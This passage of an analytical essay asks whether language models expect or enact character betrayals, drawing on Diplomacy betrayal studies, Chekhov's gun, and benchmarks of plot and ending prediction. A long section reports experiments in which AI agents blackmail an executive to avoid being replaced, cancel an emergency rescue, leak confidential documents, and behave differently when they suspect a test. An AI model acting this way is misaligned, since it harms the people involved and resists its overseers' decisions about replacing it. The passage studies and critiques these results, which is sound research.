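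Clues matter for heel turns too, even though there is no hidden fact to discover. If a convincing turn requires preparation, a hero who is about to fall should already show a grievance, a temptation or a growing willingness to cut corners. A hero with none of these is unlikely to turn in the next chapter, although the author could introduce one later.

Commenters on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* also argued about what this means for chatbots. One suggested that post-training would already have removed pretenders who slip at random, leaving those who wait for a particular trigger phrase. Another replied that training penalises any pretender who slips, so it reduces their total even if the careful ones lose less. They can both be right. If training removed 18 of the 20 clue-leaving villains in the example and none of the other 10, the overall share of villains would fall from 3% to 1.2%,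 but good behaviour after that would offer little further reassurance. Neither commenter had measurements, but their argument implies that a chatbot that turned because it was imitating a storybook traitor should usually drop hints beforehand, as storybook traitors do.

### Betrayal between real players

No author plants clues to a real betrayal. The best early evidence on whether real betrayers give themselves away comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command the European powers of 1914, negotiate in private messages and then submit their moves at the same time. The game has no dice, so players need allies to make progress, but the most prestigious result is to win alone.

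Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, collected 249 online games with 145,000 messages. They counted two players as friends if each had supported the other's armies over at least three game seasons, and as betrayer and victim if such a friendship ended in at least two hostile acts. The players' moves made these relationships unambiguous, as they rarely are in fiction.

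In the game Diplomacy, friendships were about five times as likely to turn hostile as hostile pairs were to become friends. A friendship two seasons old had a 35% chance of ending, and a conflict of the same age had a 7% chance of being resolved. Because these are rates, the imbalance between good and bad characters in the invented table does not affect them, and they differ in the direction the commenters expected. But Diplomacy rewards betrayal, and a player who breaks an alliance to win is hardly a villain. The figures would be a poor guide to children's films, and a worse one to ordinary conversations, such as one about a spreadsheet.

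Betrayal was less likely after long cooperation, with a risk of 23% among pairs who had helped each other for ten or more seasons. Trust may grow with time, or the opportunists may already have defected, leaving a larger share of loyal allies among the friendships that survived. Similarly, as a story's chapters pass, concealed villains make up a smaller share of the characters who have done nothing wrong so far.

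Niculae and colleagues looked for early signs of betrayal by matching each betrayal with a similar friendship that lasted and comparing the messages sent while both pairs were still on good terms. The future betrayers were more cheerful than their counterparts in lasting friendships. They also planned ahead less than their victims did, using fewer words like "next" and "thereafter". The researchers suggested that the cheerfulness might be overcompensation. If so, friendliness is sometimes a sign of insincerity.

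The signals were weak. A statistical classifier that used them was right 57% of the time about whether a season came from a friendship that would end in betrayal, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 52% of the time. If the classifier was equally accurate on both kinds of friendship, a warning from it would raise a 3% probability of betrayal to only about 4%. It would multiply the odds by about 1.3, compared with 4 for the invented clue in a novel.

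A second classifier was meant to identify the season just before the last friendly act. Such seasons made up 14% of its data. It scored 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of its alarms that were right with the share of betrayals it caught. Of its false alarms, 39% came within two seasons of the last friendly act, so some were just early. As the break approached, the betrayer became more positive but less polite, while the victim became more polite and made more requests.

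Niculae and colleagues describe their classifier as outperforming the players, who did not see the betrayals coming, but this comparison is less impressive than it sounds because the data contain only friendships in which the victim was still cooperating. A player who grew suspicious would have attacked first or stopped helping, so the data exclude players who correctly suspected a betrayal. The remaining victims therefore performed at chance by construction.

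The moves also cannot show when the betrayer decided to attack. A player who planned the attack from the start resembles Hans, and one who gave in to temptation in the last season made something like a heel turn, but the game record looks the same for both. For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Denis Peskov and colleagues had Diplomacy players label each message as honest or deceptive when they sent it, and had the recipients mark which messages they believed, for a total of 17,289 messages. A model that used the conversation so far and the balance of power between the players detected lies nearly as well as the human recipients. Labels like these could show whether a traitor had been lying since the alliance began or only started shortly before breaking it.

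## Chekhov's gun and planted details

Readers look for hints about a hidden villain because they assume that a conspicuous detail is there for a reason. The best-known version of that assumption is Chekhov's gun, the principle that whatever a story plants early should matter later. A language model that had learned this principle might continue a prompt as if the details in it should matter later, including details about how good a character is.

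### What Chekhov advised

In November 1889, the Russian playwright Anton Chekhov wrote to a younger writer, Aleksandr Lazarev, that nobody should put a loaded rifle on stage without meaning to fire it, because it is wrong to make promises one does not intend to keep. The rifle stood for a monologue in Lazarev's play that was unrelated to the rest of it.

Two of Chekhov's acquaintances remembered him making similar remarks. Ilya Gurlyand recalled in 1904 that Chekhov had said a pistol on the wall in the first act should go off in the next one. In Sergei Shchukin's 1911 memoir, Chekhov tells him to remove everything irrelevant to the story, and adds that a rifle on the wall in the first chapter must either go off in the second or third or be removed.

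In all three versions Chekhov is telling writers to cut idle details, not to plant more guns. A writer who finds an idle rifle in a draft can fire it or remove it, and for Lazarev's monologue Chekhov's advice was to cut it. In *The Seagull* (1896), the young writer Treplev lays a gull he has shot at the feet of the woman he loves and tells her that he will soon kill himself in the same way, which he eventually does. But in *The Cherry Orchard* (1904), a governess carries a rifle and a clerk shows off a revolver while hinting at suicide, and neither weapon goes off.

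### What a reader can infer

If an author follows Chekhov's advice, every detail left in the finished story matters, but not everything important has to appear early. A reader who expects hints before a traitor is revealed is relying on a different convention, that authors should play fair.

The inference also depends on how often the author mentions objects that don't matter to the plot. Suppose a room contains fifty objects, one of which will matter, and the author always mentions that one. If the author mentions each of the others with a probability of 2%, about one of them appears too, so an object on the page has roughly a 50% chance of mattering. If the probability is 20%, about ten of them appear and the chance falls to 9%. In his 1968 essay "The Reality Effect", the critic Roland Barthes discussed one such object, a barometer in a story by Flaubert. It has no part in the plot, and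 he argued that it is there to make the room seem real.

Even when an author follows the principle strictly, the reader can't use it to work out how a detail will matter. In Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, one of Sir Henry Baskerville's boots vanishes from his London hotel. An experienced reader will be sure that the boot is important, but may not guess that the villain wants it to teach his hound Sir Henry's scent.

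False clues exploit this gap. In the same novel, the butler Barrymore holds a candle to a window at night, and he looks like a suspect in the death of his former master. He is signalling to his wife's brother, an escaped convict whom the couple are feeding. The candle does matter, so Conan Doyle hasn't broken Chekhov's rule, but a reader who concludes that Barrymore is the murderer has gone too far:

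P(guilty | suspicious detail) = P(detail matters) × P(guilty | detail matters)

In a tightly written mystery, the first factor may be close to 1. If six characters behave suspiciously and only one is guilty, the second factor is about 1 in 6.

### Is virtue a gun on the wall?

Chekhov's gun does not support the Waluigi argument, because describing a virtue does not promise that the virtue will fail. A rifle on a wall does nothing until someone fires it, whereas a virtue is usually in use from the start. George Bailey in *It's a Wonderful Life* is generous throughout the film, and at the end the neighbours he has helped bring him the money he needs. An author can also have a virtue tested, exploited or lost. Only losing it would be a heel turn, and Chekhov's principle gives no reason to expect that outcome over the others.

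Some descriptions of virtue are more like Chekhov's gun. "She had never told a lie in her life" makes a reader expect a scene in which a lie would be useful. She might then lie, or tell the truth and suffer for it, and either would satisfy the reader. A chatbot's instructions seldom create that kind of suspense. For example, every honest answer fulfills "The assistant is honest." An instruction never to reveal a password does introduce a detail that stays unused as long as the model obeys, but only measurement can show whether naming a forbidden act makes a model more likely to commit it.

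### Setups and payoffs in book summaries

*Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (Yun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models follow up on details that a story has planted. It divided each planted detail into three parts. The foreshadow is the setup, such as Sir Henry's missing boot. The payoff is the event that resolves it, such as the discovery that the villain used the boot to train his hound. The trigger comes between them and is the condition that must hold before the payoff makes sense. Here, the detectives must first learn that there is a hound and that the villain needs a scent for it.

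Yun and colleagues collected their examples from BookSum, a set of human-written book summaries. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed pairs of sentences, a setup and its payoff, and another model checked that the payoff resolved the setup. Two models then judged whether the setup was concrete and unresolved when it appeared, whether the payoff added something new, whether enough text separated the two, and whether the setup looked like deliberate foreshadowing only in hindsight. The researchers kept only the pairs that both judges accepted on every count.

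This left 629 setup–payoff pairs from 148 books, with a median gap of 13 sentences and a longest gap of 230. Two people checked a sample of 100 pairs, and one accepted 89 and the other 96. Because every setup in the collection has a payoff, it can't show how often setups in fiction pay off. Nearly half of the setups are objects, about a third are events, and the rest are speech acts, rules or symbols, with no category for a character's virtue.

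In the main test, the researchers cut each summary off just before the payoff and asked a model to continue. A judge, also a language model, compared the continuation with the real payoff and scored it 1 if it entailed the payoff, 0.5 if it was neutral and 0 if it contradicted the payoff. If *e*, *n* and *c* are the shares of the three verdicts, the average score is *s* = *e* + 0.5*n*. Since the shares add up to 1, the lead of matching continuations over contradictory ones is *e* − *c* = 2*s* − 1.

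| Model | Plain prompt | Lead of matches over contradictions | Yun and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.657 | 31 points | 0.940 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.583 | 17 points | 0.898 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.569 | 14 points | 0.911 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.530 | 6 points | 0.802 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.517 | 3 points | 0.797 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.481 | −4 points | 0.781 |

With a plain prompt, the smaller models matched the real payoff barely more often than they contradicted it. Yun and colleagues conclude that models often write a fluent next sentence without addressing the unresolved setup. Their method keeps a list of pending setups, checks which triggers have occurred in the story, and adds the matching payoffs to the prompt as requirements. The model then only has to write the payoff it was given, so the high scores show that it can follow a plot instruction but don't show that it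 could have found the payoff alone.

The low scores are also weaker evidence against the models than they seem. A continuation that resolves the setup differently from the book may count as neutral or contradictory, even if it satisfies Chekhov's principle. The researchers also selected setups that look like foreshadowing only in hindsight, which should be the hardest for a reader to anticipate. They did not test human readers on the truncated summaries, so it is unclear what a good score would be.

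A separate experiment found nearly the opposite fault. The models read each summary one sentence at a time, with a reminder of the unresolved setup in the prompt, and had to decide when the payoff had arrived. GPT-4.1-mini placed the payoff within three sentences of the right spot in 58% of cases. It was too early 235 times and too late only 17 times. Qwen2.5-3B was too early 601 times out of 629. With Yun and colleagues' method, GPT-4.1-mini's early calls fell to 166 and its accuracy rose to about 70%.

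The most common mistake was to treat an intention or a preparation as the event. A small bias can cause many such errors, because the model has to answer the same question after every sentence. With a gap of 13 sentences, a false alarm rate of 3.5% per sentence would make the model report the event too early in about 37% of stories, which is GPT-4.1-mini's rate. The models therefore seem to expect payoffs readily when a prompt points to the setup, but to overlook them when they have to remember the setup themselves.

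Yun and colleagues tested four small open models and two of the smaller commercial ones, so larger models may do better. Summaries are also unusual stories because they follow Chekhov's principle more strictly than novels do. Someone who condenses a novel to a few pages keeps details that matter to the plot, like the boot, and leaves out those that don't, like the barometer. A model that learned from summaries how often details matter would overestimate how often they matter in novels, and presumably in ordinary email.

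### An affair in the inbox

Safety researchers have worried about the reverse problem, that a model may use whatever its prompt contains. In Anthropic's June 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, models acted as "Alex", an AI agent that could read a fictional company's email and send messages without approval. Its standing instructions were to serve American interests. From the emails, Alex learned that the company was moving to a global strategy and that Kyle Johnson, a new executive, would replace Alex with another system at 5 p.m. It also learned from them that Kyle was married and having an affair.

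The experimenters used the emails to close off ethical alternatives to blackmail, implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the board was out of reach, and that anyone who took over Kyle's job would share his views. They also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They then ran each of 16 models through the scenario 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Qwen3-235B did so in 9% and Llama 4 Maverick in none.

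Anthropic itself pointed out that the prompts put many important facts right next to each other. This could have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, making the model inclined to use everything in the prompt, including the affair, which it might otherwise have ignored.

Anthropic's control runs limit how much this effect can explain. When the experimenters removed both the threat to Alex and the conflict over strategy, no model blackmailed Kyle, although the affair was still in the emails. In another version, Kyle still planned to replace Alex, but Alex had no assigned goal and the new system had the same priorities. GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80% to about zero, while Claude Opus 4's fell only from 96% to 86%. The secret alone therefore did not lead to blackmail, and some models blackmailed Kyle with less motive than others. The secret might still contribute in the way a planted gun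 does, since characters in a story also need a conflict before they have a reason to fire it.

A more extreme version gives a better hint of the effect. Kyle is trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and Alex can cancel the call to the emergency services. Willison reproduces part of the alert, which lists the failed cooling units, estimates how long Kyle can survive and gives the code for cancelling the rescue. Anthropic left out of its results any model that cancelled the rescue in more than 1% of control runs, which gave it no motive to let Kyle die. Anthropic attributed these cancellations to the models misunderstanding the scenario. That may be right, but a model that enters a code just because the code is there would behave the same way.

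### Is it only a story?

Critics of Anthropic's study argued that the scenario reads like fiction built to make blackmail as tempting as possible. Almost every detail bears on an AI that is about to be shut down and must react, while real office email has no such focus. They thought the model recognises the genre and writes the scene the text has been building to. Some critics added that blackmail was not clearly wrong even inside the story, since the model had no other way to protect its mission, and compared the study to putting a model in a trolley problem and announcing that it is willing to kill.

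Defenders of the study accepted much of the first point. They agreed that the model was predicting how such a text would continue, because it produces every answer that way. But developers had trained these models not to blackmail anyone, and the training failed when nobody had asked for blackmail. A contrived case can prove that a failure exists without showing how common it is. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz sides with Anthropic on the moral question. He says the pseudonymous critic nostalgebraist seems to think that blackmail would at some point be the right thing for the AI to do, a view that Mowshowitz and Anthropic reject.

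The story explanation is worrying if a model can mistake a real situation for the start of a thriller, because real inboxes sometimes contain affairs, deadlines and redundancies. But a model that blackmails only when its prompt is crowded and dramatic should be much safer in ordinary use than one would expect from the 96% blackmail rate.

To find out whether Claude Opus 4 thought the scenario was real, Anthropic asked it to decide first whether it was in a test or in actual use. It said it was in a test in 64.8% of 500 runs, and blackmailed Kyle in 6.5% of those. It said the situation was real in 21.4% of runs, and blackmailed him in 55.1% of those. Anthropic suggested that more realistic scenarios might therefore produce more blackmail.

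These figures don't refute the story explanation. A model that suspects a test may behave well because it expects to be graded, and a character in a thriller would also believe that the events are real. Asking the question seems to have changed the outcome too. Blackmail runs from the two groups make up 16% of all runs, and the total would be only 30% even if every run without a clear answer had ended in blackmail. Without the question, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed Kyle in at least 86% of runs.

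### Changing the details

One critic rewrote the scenario to resemble an ordinary business decision. The company was switching one of its products from Claude Opus 4 to OpenAI's o3, and the staff were more professional and less hurried. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in only one of 30 runs, or one of the 20 runs that included an affair it could use as a threat. It still resisted the change in about half of the runs, for example by leaking the affair to colleagues or inventing technical objections.

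The critic then deleted one instruction, which told the model to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In ten runs of a realistic version that still included the affair, the model no longer tried to preserve itself. Deleting the same instruction from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail. Ten runs are few, but they suggest that the instruction mattered more than the affair in the realistic version, and that something else in the original could make up for the missing instruction.

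*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* (2026) reports a larger replication with seven smaller open models, each run 100 times per condition. Gemma 3 12B blackmailed Kyle in 28% of runs, Ministral 8B in 18% and Llama 3.1 70B in 3%, while three models never did. In the three models tested with each pressure separately, neither the strategic conflict nor the threat of replacement produced blackmail in more than 1% of runs. A model that never resorted to blackmail in 100 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 3%.

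The replication also measured noticing the affair separately from using it. The experimenters searched the models' reasoning for words about leverage, exploitation or coercion. Ministral 8B used such words in 99% of its runs but usually sent a polite, professional email. When Gemma 3 12B faced only the strategic conflict, it mentioned leverage in 90% of runs but never blackmailed Kyle. Chekhov's gun may explain why these models kept noticing the affair, but noticing it was not enough to make them use it.

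Adding three lines of instruction changed the rates far more. The lines allowed the use of personal information about "key stakeholders" and declared all strategies acceptable. Ministral 8B's blackmail rate rose from 18% to 68% and Gemma's from 28% to 61%, but the rate for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose only from 0% to 1%. Lines forbidding harm to people and the use of personal affairs as leverage reduced the rates to 8% for Ministral and 15% for Gemma. The permissive lines draw attention to the affair and also permit its use, so the experiment can't show which of these raised the rates.

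The threat of discovery also matters. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that three leading models behaved harmfully less often when their instructions stated a higher probability of an audit, with reductions of 18 to 49 percentage points. A planted detail alone does not easily explain results like this, since the probability of an audit can change while the affair stays the same.

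Newer models have largely stopped resorting to blackmail in this scenario, though not all of them have. The team that ran the small-model replication tested the scenario on 22 models. The latest ones from Anthropic and OpenAI blackmailed Kyle in at most 1% of runs, while DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 94%. The Claude models recognised the opportunity for blackmail in every run and declined it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also identified the scenario as a test, which may partly explain its good behaviour.

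In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give Anthropic's later explanation of the original failures. They think Claude Opus 4's generation of models had little safety training for situations in which a model uses tools, so the models treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what they had learned in pre-training about AIs in such stories. In a related test, in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. Changing the name doesn't change the opportunity or the motive, so this result favours an explanation based on character over one based on planted details.

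One of their remedies comes close to training a model to leave Chekhov's gun unfired. The developers took their existing safety exercises, which were ordinary chats, and added tools that did not help with the user's request. Training on these versions substantially reduced misbehaviour in the blackmail scenario and similar tests. The models may have learned that they need not use an available tool, or they may have become used to behaving well when tools were present. Kutasov and colleagues did not compare the two explanations.

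Anthropic's study also contains a rough test of whether a stated virtue works like Chekhov's gun, making its violation more likely. The experimenters gave Claude Opus 4 one of eight goals and a chance to leak confidential documents to a rival company that shared its goal. It leaked them in 2% of runs when told to put ethical principles first, the lowest rate for any goal. The rate was 26% when it was told to promote safe and responsible AI and 20% when its goal was rapid AI deployment, but with 100 runs for each goal, that difference could be chance. At least in this scenario, the instruction to be ethical did not evoke an unethical character.

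None of these experiments shows that the model resorts to blackmail because the affair reads like a planted detail. Removing the affair would not test this, because the model would then have nothing to blackmail Kyle with. A model that plans would use the affair to prevent the shutdown even if it had never been trained on fiction. A test would have to distinguish that model from one that uses the affair because it is continuing a story and the text has drawn attention to it.

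| Detail in the emails | Planner | Story-continuer |
|---|---|---|
| Useful and conspicuous | Uses it | Uses it |
| Useful but buried among routine messages | Uses it | Mostly ignores it |
| Conspicuous but useless | Ignores it | Finds a use for it |

Anthropic's main scenario covers only the first row, where the two kinds of model behave alike. For the second row, researchers could keep the affair but surround it with hundreds of dull emails and several other secrets, then ask the model about Kyle's marriage afterwards to check that it had read the relevant message. If burying the affair reduced blackmail from 80% to 60%, about 80 runs of each version would usually be enough to detect the difference. For the third row, they could plant a harmless oddity, such as a colleague's repeated mentions of a spare key to the roof, and count how often the key appears in Alex's plans.

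## How well models predict turns and endings

Yun and colleagues found that language models often leave a story's setup unresolved unless the prompt includes a reminder. A heel turn may have no clear setup, so predicting one also requires a sense of how often good characters turn bad. No published study seems to measure that sense directly, but several come close. The oldest tests whether models can recognize a pattern in a finished story.

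### Tropes in film synopses

Su, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Narrative Reasoning Limits of Large Language Models*, had models read film synopses and pick each film's tropes from a list. One trope was "Heroic Sacrifice", in which a character gives up life or well-being to protect others. A model that only looks for a death will mislabel films in which characters die in accidents.

The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of the model's picks that were right) and recall *R* (the share of the right tropes that the model picked):

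F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

On a scale from 0 to 100, people scored 64.9 and random guessing scored 14.0. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored only 15.3 when it had to reason step by step and name all the tropes at once. Asking it about one trope at a time raised its score to 27.1, slightly above the 25.0 of an older system trained for this task.

Even then, GPT-4 found 44.4% of the tropes (its recall), and 19.5% of the tropes it named were correct (its precision). It named about 2.3 tropes for every one in the answer key. Meta's small LLaMA-2 answered yes to almost every question, so it found 98% of the tropes, but only 8% of its picks were correct. A model like that would report heel turns in stories that have none. Su and colleagues also added words associated with a trope to synopses that lacked it. This misled the models, especially when they reasoned step by step, so they were evidently relying partly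 on vocabulary.

These models are long out of date, and nobody seems to have published newer scores for recognising tropes. *CineSubBench* (2026) gives models the subtitles of entire films and has them write a synopsis with the turning points, state the film's message and choose among 22 genres, but it does not cover tropes.

There is better evidence that newer models can recognise changes in a story. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a paper from the South Korean university KAIST, Jung, Kim and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to mark the main events in stories and label what each one changed. In a sample of 30 stories, at least two of the three human annotators accepted 91.9% of the events. For events that all three accepted, agreement between GPT-6 Sol's labels and the human majority ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 depending on the label, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.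 One label covers changes in a character's thoughts, feelings or motives, which a heel turn normally involves, but it does not distinguish a good character turning bad from a bad one reforming.

### A hundred guesses at the ending

For prediction, the most thorough method comes from Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*. They wanted to measure tension in stories, on the theory that a tense story keeps its ending hard to guess. Their method, 100-Endings, works like this:

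1. Split the story into sentences and stop after each one, from 10% to 99% of the way through, skipping stops that follow a very short sentence.
2. At each stop, give the text so far to Qwen3-32B, a chat model from Alibaba, and have it describe in two or three sentences how the story ends. Repeat this 100 times.
3. Have a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compare each predicted ending with the actual rest of the story and answer Y for a match or N for a miss.
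4. Count the misses. If 85 of the 100 endings miss, the "no-rate" at that stop is 85%.

A story's score is the average of its no-rates. The researchers also report the average for the last fifth of the story, when a reader might expect to see the ending coming.

| Stories | Number | Average no-rate | No-rate in the last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker*, 1945–2019 | 261 | 76.5% | 60.7% |
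| Tell Me a Story (amateur, curated) | 100 | 69.3% | 31.1% |
| StoryStar (amateur, from a public website) | 100 | 65.6% | 37.5% |
| Ten leading language models | 320 | 63.0% | 21.5% |

The groups differ far more near the end than on average. In the last fifth, Qwen guessed the outcome almost four times out of five for model-written stories, but two times out of five for *New Yorker* stories. Among the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6's stories had a late no-rate of 13.7%, compared with 32.9% for GPT-5.2's. Model-written stories tend to resemble one another, which presumably makes them easier for another model to guess.

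*New Yorker* stories are also longer, averaging about 3,400 words against 1,400 for the models' stories, so there is more to guess in their last fifth. But when Sui and colleagues sorted all the stories into four groups by length, the *New Yorker* stories still had the highest late no-rate in every group, and the models' stories had the lowest in three of the four. Qwen's training data may have included some of the *New Yorker* stories, but that would have made their endings easier to guess and narrowed the gap.

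In a check against human readers, five humanities scholars rated how well six model-written stories kept up their tension. Stories with higher no-rates tended to get higher ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.66, but with only six stories the uncertainty runs from −0.50 to 1.00. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not statistically significant, and point out that the ratings and the no-rate ordered 11 of the 15 possible pairs of stories the same way.

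In a second check, three of the scholars tested the judge by labelling 600 predicted endings from the same six stories, with two scholars labelling each ending. The two agreed on 70.5% of the endings, and the judge's labels matched theirs on 68.3% of those. The judge did worst in the last third of the stories, where its chance-corrected agreement with the scholars was 0.27, compared with 0.50 between the scholars.

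The judge also used a looser standard than the scholars, who were to accept an ending only if its specific event happened in the story. The judge's instructions, printed in the paper's appendix, were to accept an ending that got the broad direction right, and a matching emotional arc could be enough. This may be why the judge accepted 88 endings that both scholars rejected, but rejected only 46 that both accepted. Such errors would have to differ greatly between magazine stories and model-written ones to create a 39-point gap by themselves. Neither check included any fiction by people, so they can't rule this out.

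### Why a miss does not reveal the expectation

The no-rate shows how often Qwen was wrong, but not what it predicted. Suppose two stories each have a no-rate of 80% halfway through. In the first, most predicted endings have the kindly uncle rob his niece, but he turns out to be honest. In the second, most have him stay honest, but he robs her. The first result would suggest that Qwen predicts betrayal too often and the second that it predicts it too rarely, but both stories get the same score.

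A high no-rate also doesn't necessarily mean the predictions are bad. If a story has five equally likely endings, even a reader who knows this will guess wrong 80% of the time. This wasn't a problem for Sui and colleagues, who were measuring stories. To measure a model, a researcher has to compare its guesses with how often each outcome occurs.

One of their examples is close to predicting a heel turn. In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village" (1956), a married man named Richard walks a guest, Rebecca, home through the snow while his wife stays behind with a cold. Rebecca shows him her tiny apartment, and they part without anything happening between them. With 91% of the story revealed, 45 of Qwen's 100 endings did not match Updike's. In one of those, Richard gently pulls Rebecca to him, while in one that matched, he reaches out but only touches the curtain.

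A husband's first infidelity is a small heel turn, and someone could count how many of the 100 endings contain it. If 30 did, judging whether 30% was too high would still take many stories, because this one has only one actual ending.

The predicted endings also did not exactly match Qwen's ordinary expectations, because the researchers raised the sampling temperature from the neutral value of 1 to 1.2 to make the endings vary more. Temperature controls how often a model picks its less likely words. If a betrayal depended on a single choice that the model gave a 5% chance, this setting would raise the chance to about 8%.

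### What the internal states contain

A model's internal activity might contain an expectation that rarely shows up in the endings sampled from it. Jung and colleagues looked for information about upcoming events in this activity. They had four open chat models, from OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral, each write 500 stories from the instruction "Write a long story". GPT-6 Sol then found 23,355 main events in the stories, about 12 per story, and labelled each as a change within a character, between characters, in the outside world, or a combination of these.

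At the end of each event, the researchers recorded the model's internal state, the numbers it had computed from the text so far. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels of later events from those numbers. They scored the predictions with average precision, which is 1 for perfect predictions and equals the label's frequency for a predictor that uses only that frequency. For the next event, the probe on OLMo scored 0.70, against a baseline of 0.47. Probes beat the baseline for at least the next four events in every model, and for the next nine in Gemma.

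The researchers also trained similar classifiers on the text alone, using numerical summaries of everything written up to that point. The probes, which use the models' internal states, reliably beat these classifiers only in predicting the next event, by 0.04 to 0.09. If two sisters have quarrelled and not made up, a reader can expect their relationship to change before long. The probes' longer-range predictions may likewise reflect what the plot so far makes likely, rather than an outcome already fixed in the model.

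The states can influence the plot, at least in one model. Jung and colleagues pushed OLMo's states at every step of the writing in the direction that the probe associated with changes between characters. At one strong setting, this raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and pushing the other way lowered it by 24. Doubling the strength increased the effect but damaged the writing, and 7 of 100 stories contained no events. The same method failed on Gemma, where both directions reduced the share and many stories became incoherent.

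None of this work concerns characters' moral direction, though the method could be used to study it. That would require labeling the events in which a good character goes bad and training a probe to predict them, but such events are rare. If 5% of a model's 500 stories contained one, there would be 25 examples, with about 15 in the 300 stories used for training, which is too few for a reliable probe. The models also wrote the stories themselves, so the probe would predict turns in a model's own story, which is different from predicting them in someone else's novel.

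Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, studied whether a model treats a text as a story at all. They gave three base models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, short texts rated from 1 to 5 for how strongly they present characters, a sequence of events and an imaginable world. They searched for features, of the same kind as GPT-4o's "toxic persona", that were more active in more story-like texts. In Llama they found 1,211 such features, about 0.1% of those they searched.

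When the researchers switched these features off, Llama got worse at predicting the next word, and the drop was larger for more story-like text. Switching off the same number of random features did not produce this pattern. In Llama's original story about repairing a bicycle, a rider swerves to avoid a car, hits a pothole and falls off. With the features most closely tied to characters switched off, Llama wrote repair instructions instead.

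The story features also helped the models choose endings. In one test, the models read four-sentence stories and picked the more coherent of two endings for each. In English, Llama got 85.0% right and Gemma 82.7%. Switching off the story features lowered these scores by 6.4 and 9.1 points more than switching off random features did. On elementary science questions, switching off the story features lowered neither model's score more than switching off random ones did. Base models can therefore usually pick the ending that fits, and this ability depends partly on their treating the text as a story.

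These features could help test Cleo Nardo's idea that extravagant praise makes a model treat a text as fiction. A researcher could give Llama the descriptions of Jane, who has an IQ of 9,000, and Alice, whose description is more modest, and compare how strongly the story features activate. If they activated much more for Jane, that would give some support to the first step of Nardo's argument. The comparison would need care, because the automatic descriptions of many of these features mention only punctuation and the ends of sentences. Even if the features identify a text as a story, they don't indicate whether it will end in betrayal.

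### Guessing the culprit

Detective stories offer a cleaner test of prediction, because the reader is looking for one hidden fact. Wagner, Keydar and Abend (2026), in *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative*, used language models as simulated readers who name a suspect at each point in a story. One of these, the "gullible reader", follows the obvious clues, as Dr Watson does. A more capable reader makes better use of the same text. A reader's accuracy *A* is the share of the story's paragraphs at which its top suspect is the real culprit, including those after the solution. The researchers measure fair play, the convention that a reader should have a real but difficult chance of solving the mystery, as

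fair play = *A*(capable reader) − *A*(gullible reader)

In their main example, Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* (1926), the concealed villain is the murderer, Dr Sheppard, who narrates the story and helps the detective Hercule Poirot. The clues are all in his account, but readers tend to trust a narrator, and the evidence seems to point to the victim's stepson.

Wagner and colleagues found that the simulated gullible reader was wrong 64% of the time in ten Poirot stories and 34% of the time in nine Sherlock Holmes stories. Human readers, tested on fewer stories, were right 66% of the time about Poirot and 75% of the time about Holmes. With human readers as the capable readers, the fair-play score was 0.33 for Poirot and 0.07 for Holmes. Christie's stories misled the gullible reader nearly twice as often as the Holmes stories did, but still gave careful readers clues they could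 use.

Models had more trouble writing such stories. In six of ten stories by Llama-3.3-70B and four of ten by GPT-4o, the capable reader had no real advantage over the gullible one. Newer and larger models did not consistently do better.

The researchers also prove a limit on surprise. Measure a reader's ignorance in bits, so that someone choosing blindly among four suspects has log₂4 = 2 bits to learn. Suppose the clues are enough to make an ideal reader certain, who has then learned all 2 bits. Another reader has been misled and gives the real culprit only a 10% chance, which puts that reader log₂10 = 3.3 bits from the truth, 1.3 bits worse off than someone with no clues at all. The two readers are then 3.3 bits apart. In general,

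surprise beyond blind guessing + information in the clues ≤ gap between the reader and the ideal reader

On average, a reader who makes the best use of the clues ends up no further from the truth than someone who guesses without them. If a model's predictions about a twist are regularly worse than such guesses, either the model is missing something in the text or the author has not included enough clues.

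Expecting twists can also mislead readers. On one Holmes story, "The Man with the Twisted Lip", the simulated gullible reader did better than the human participants. Wagner and colleagues suggest that people expected a twist and ruled out the obvious suspect, while the simulated reader believed the clues. According to the Waluigi argument, language models make this kind of mistake, looking for a hidden villain who isn't there because they have learned from stories to expect one.

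The study does not show how often language models make this mistake. Readers of a detective story know from the start that somebody is guilty and only have to work out who, whereas a reader of an ordinary novel, or a model continuing a conversation, has to judge whether anyone is hiding something at all. The study also counted only each reader's top suspect, because the probabilities might not be calibrated (things given a 20% chance should happen about 20% of the time). The Waluigi argument depends on those probabilities.

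### A test for heel turns

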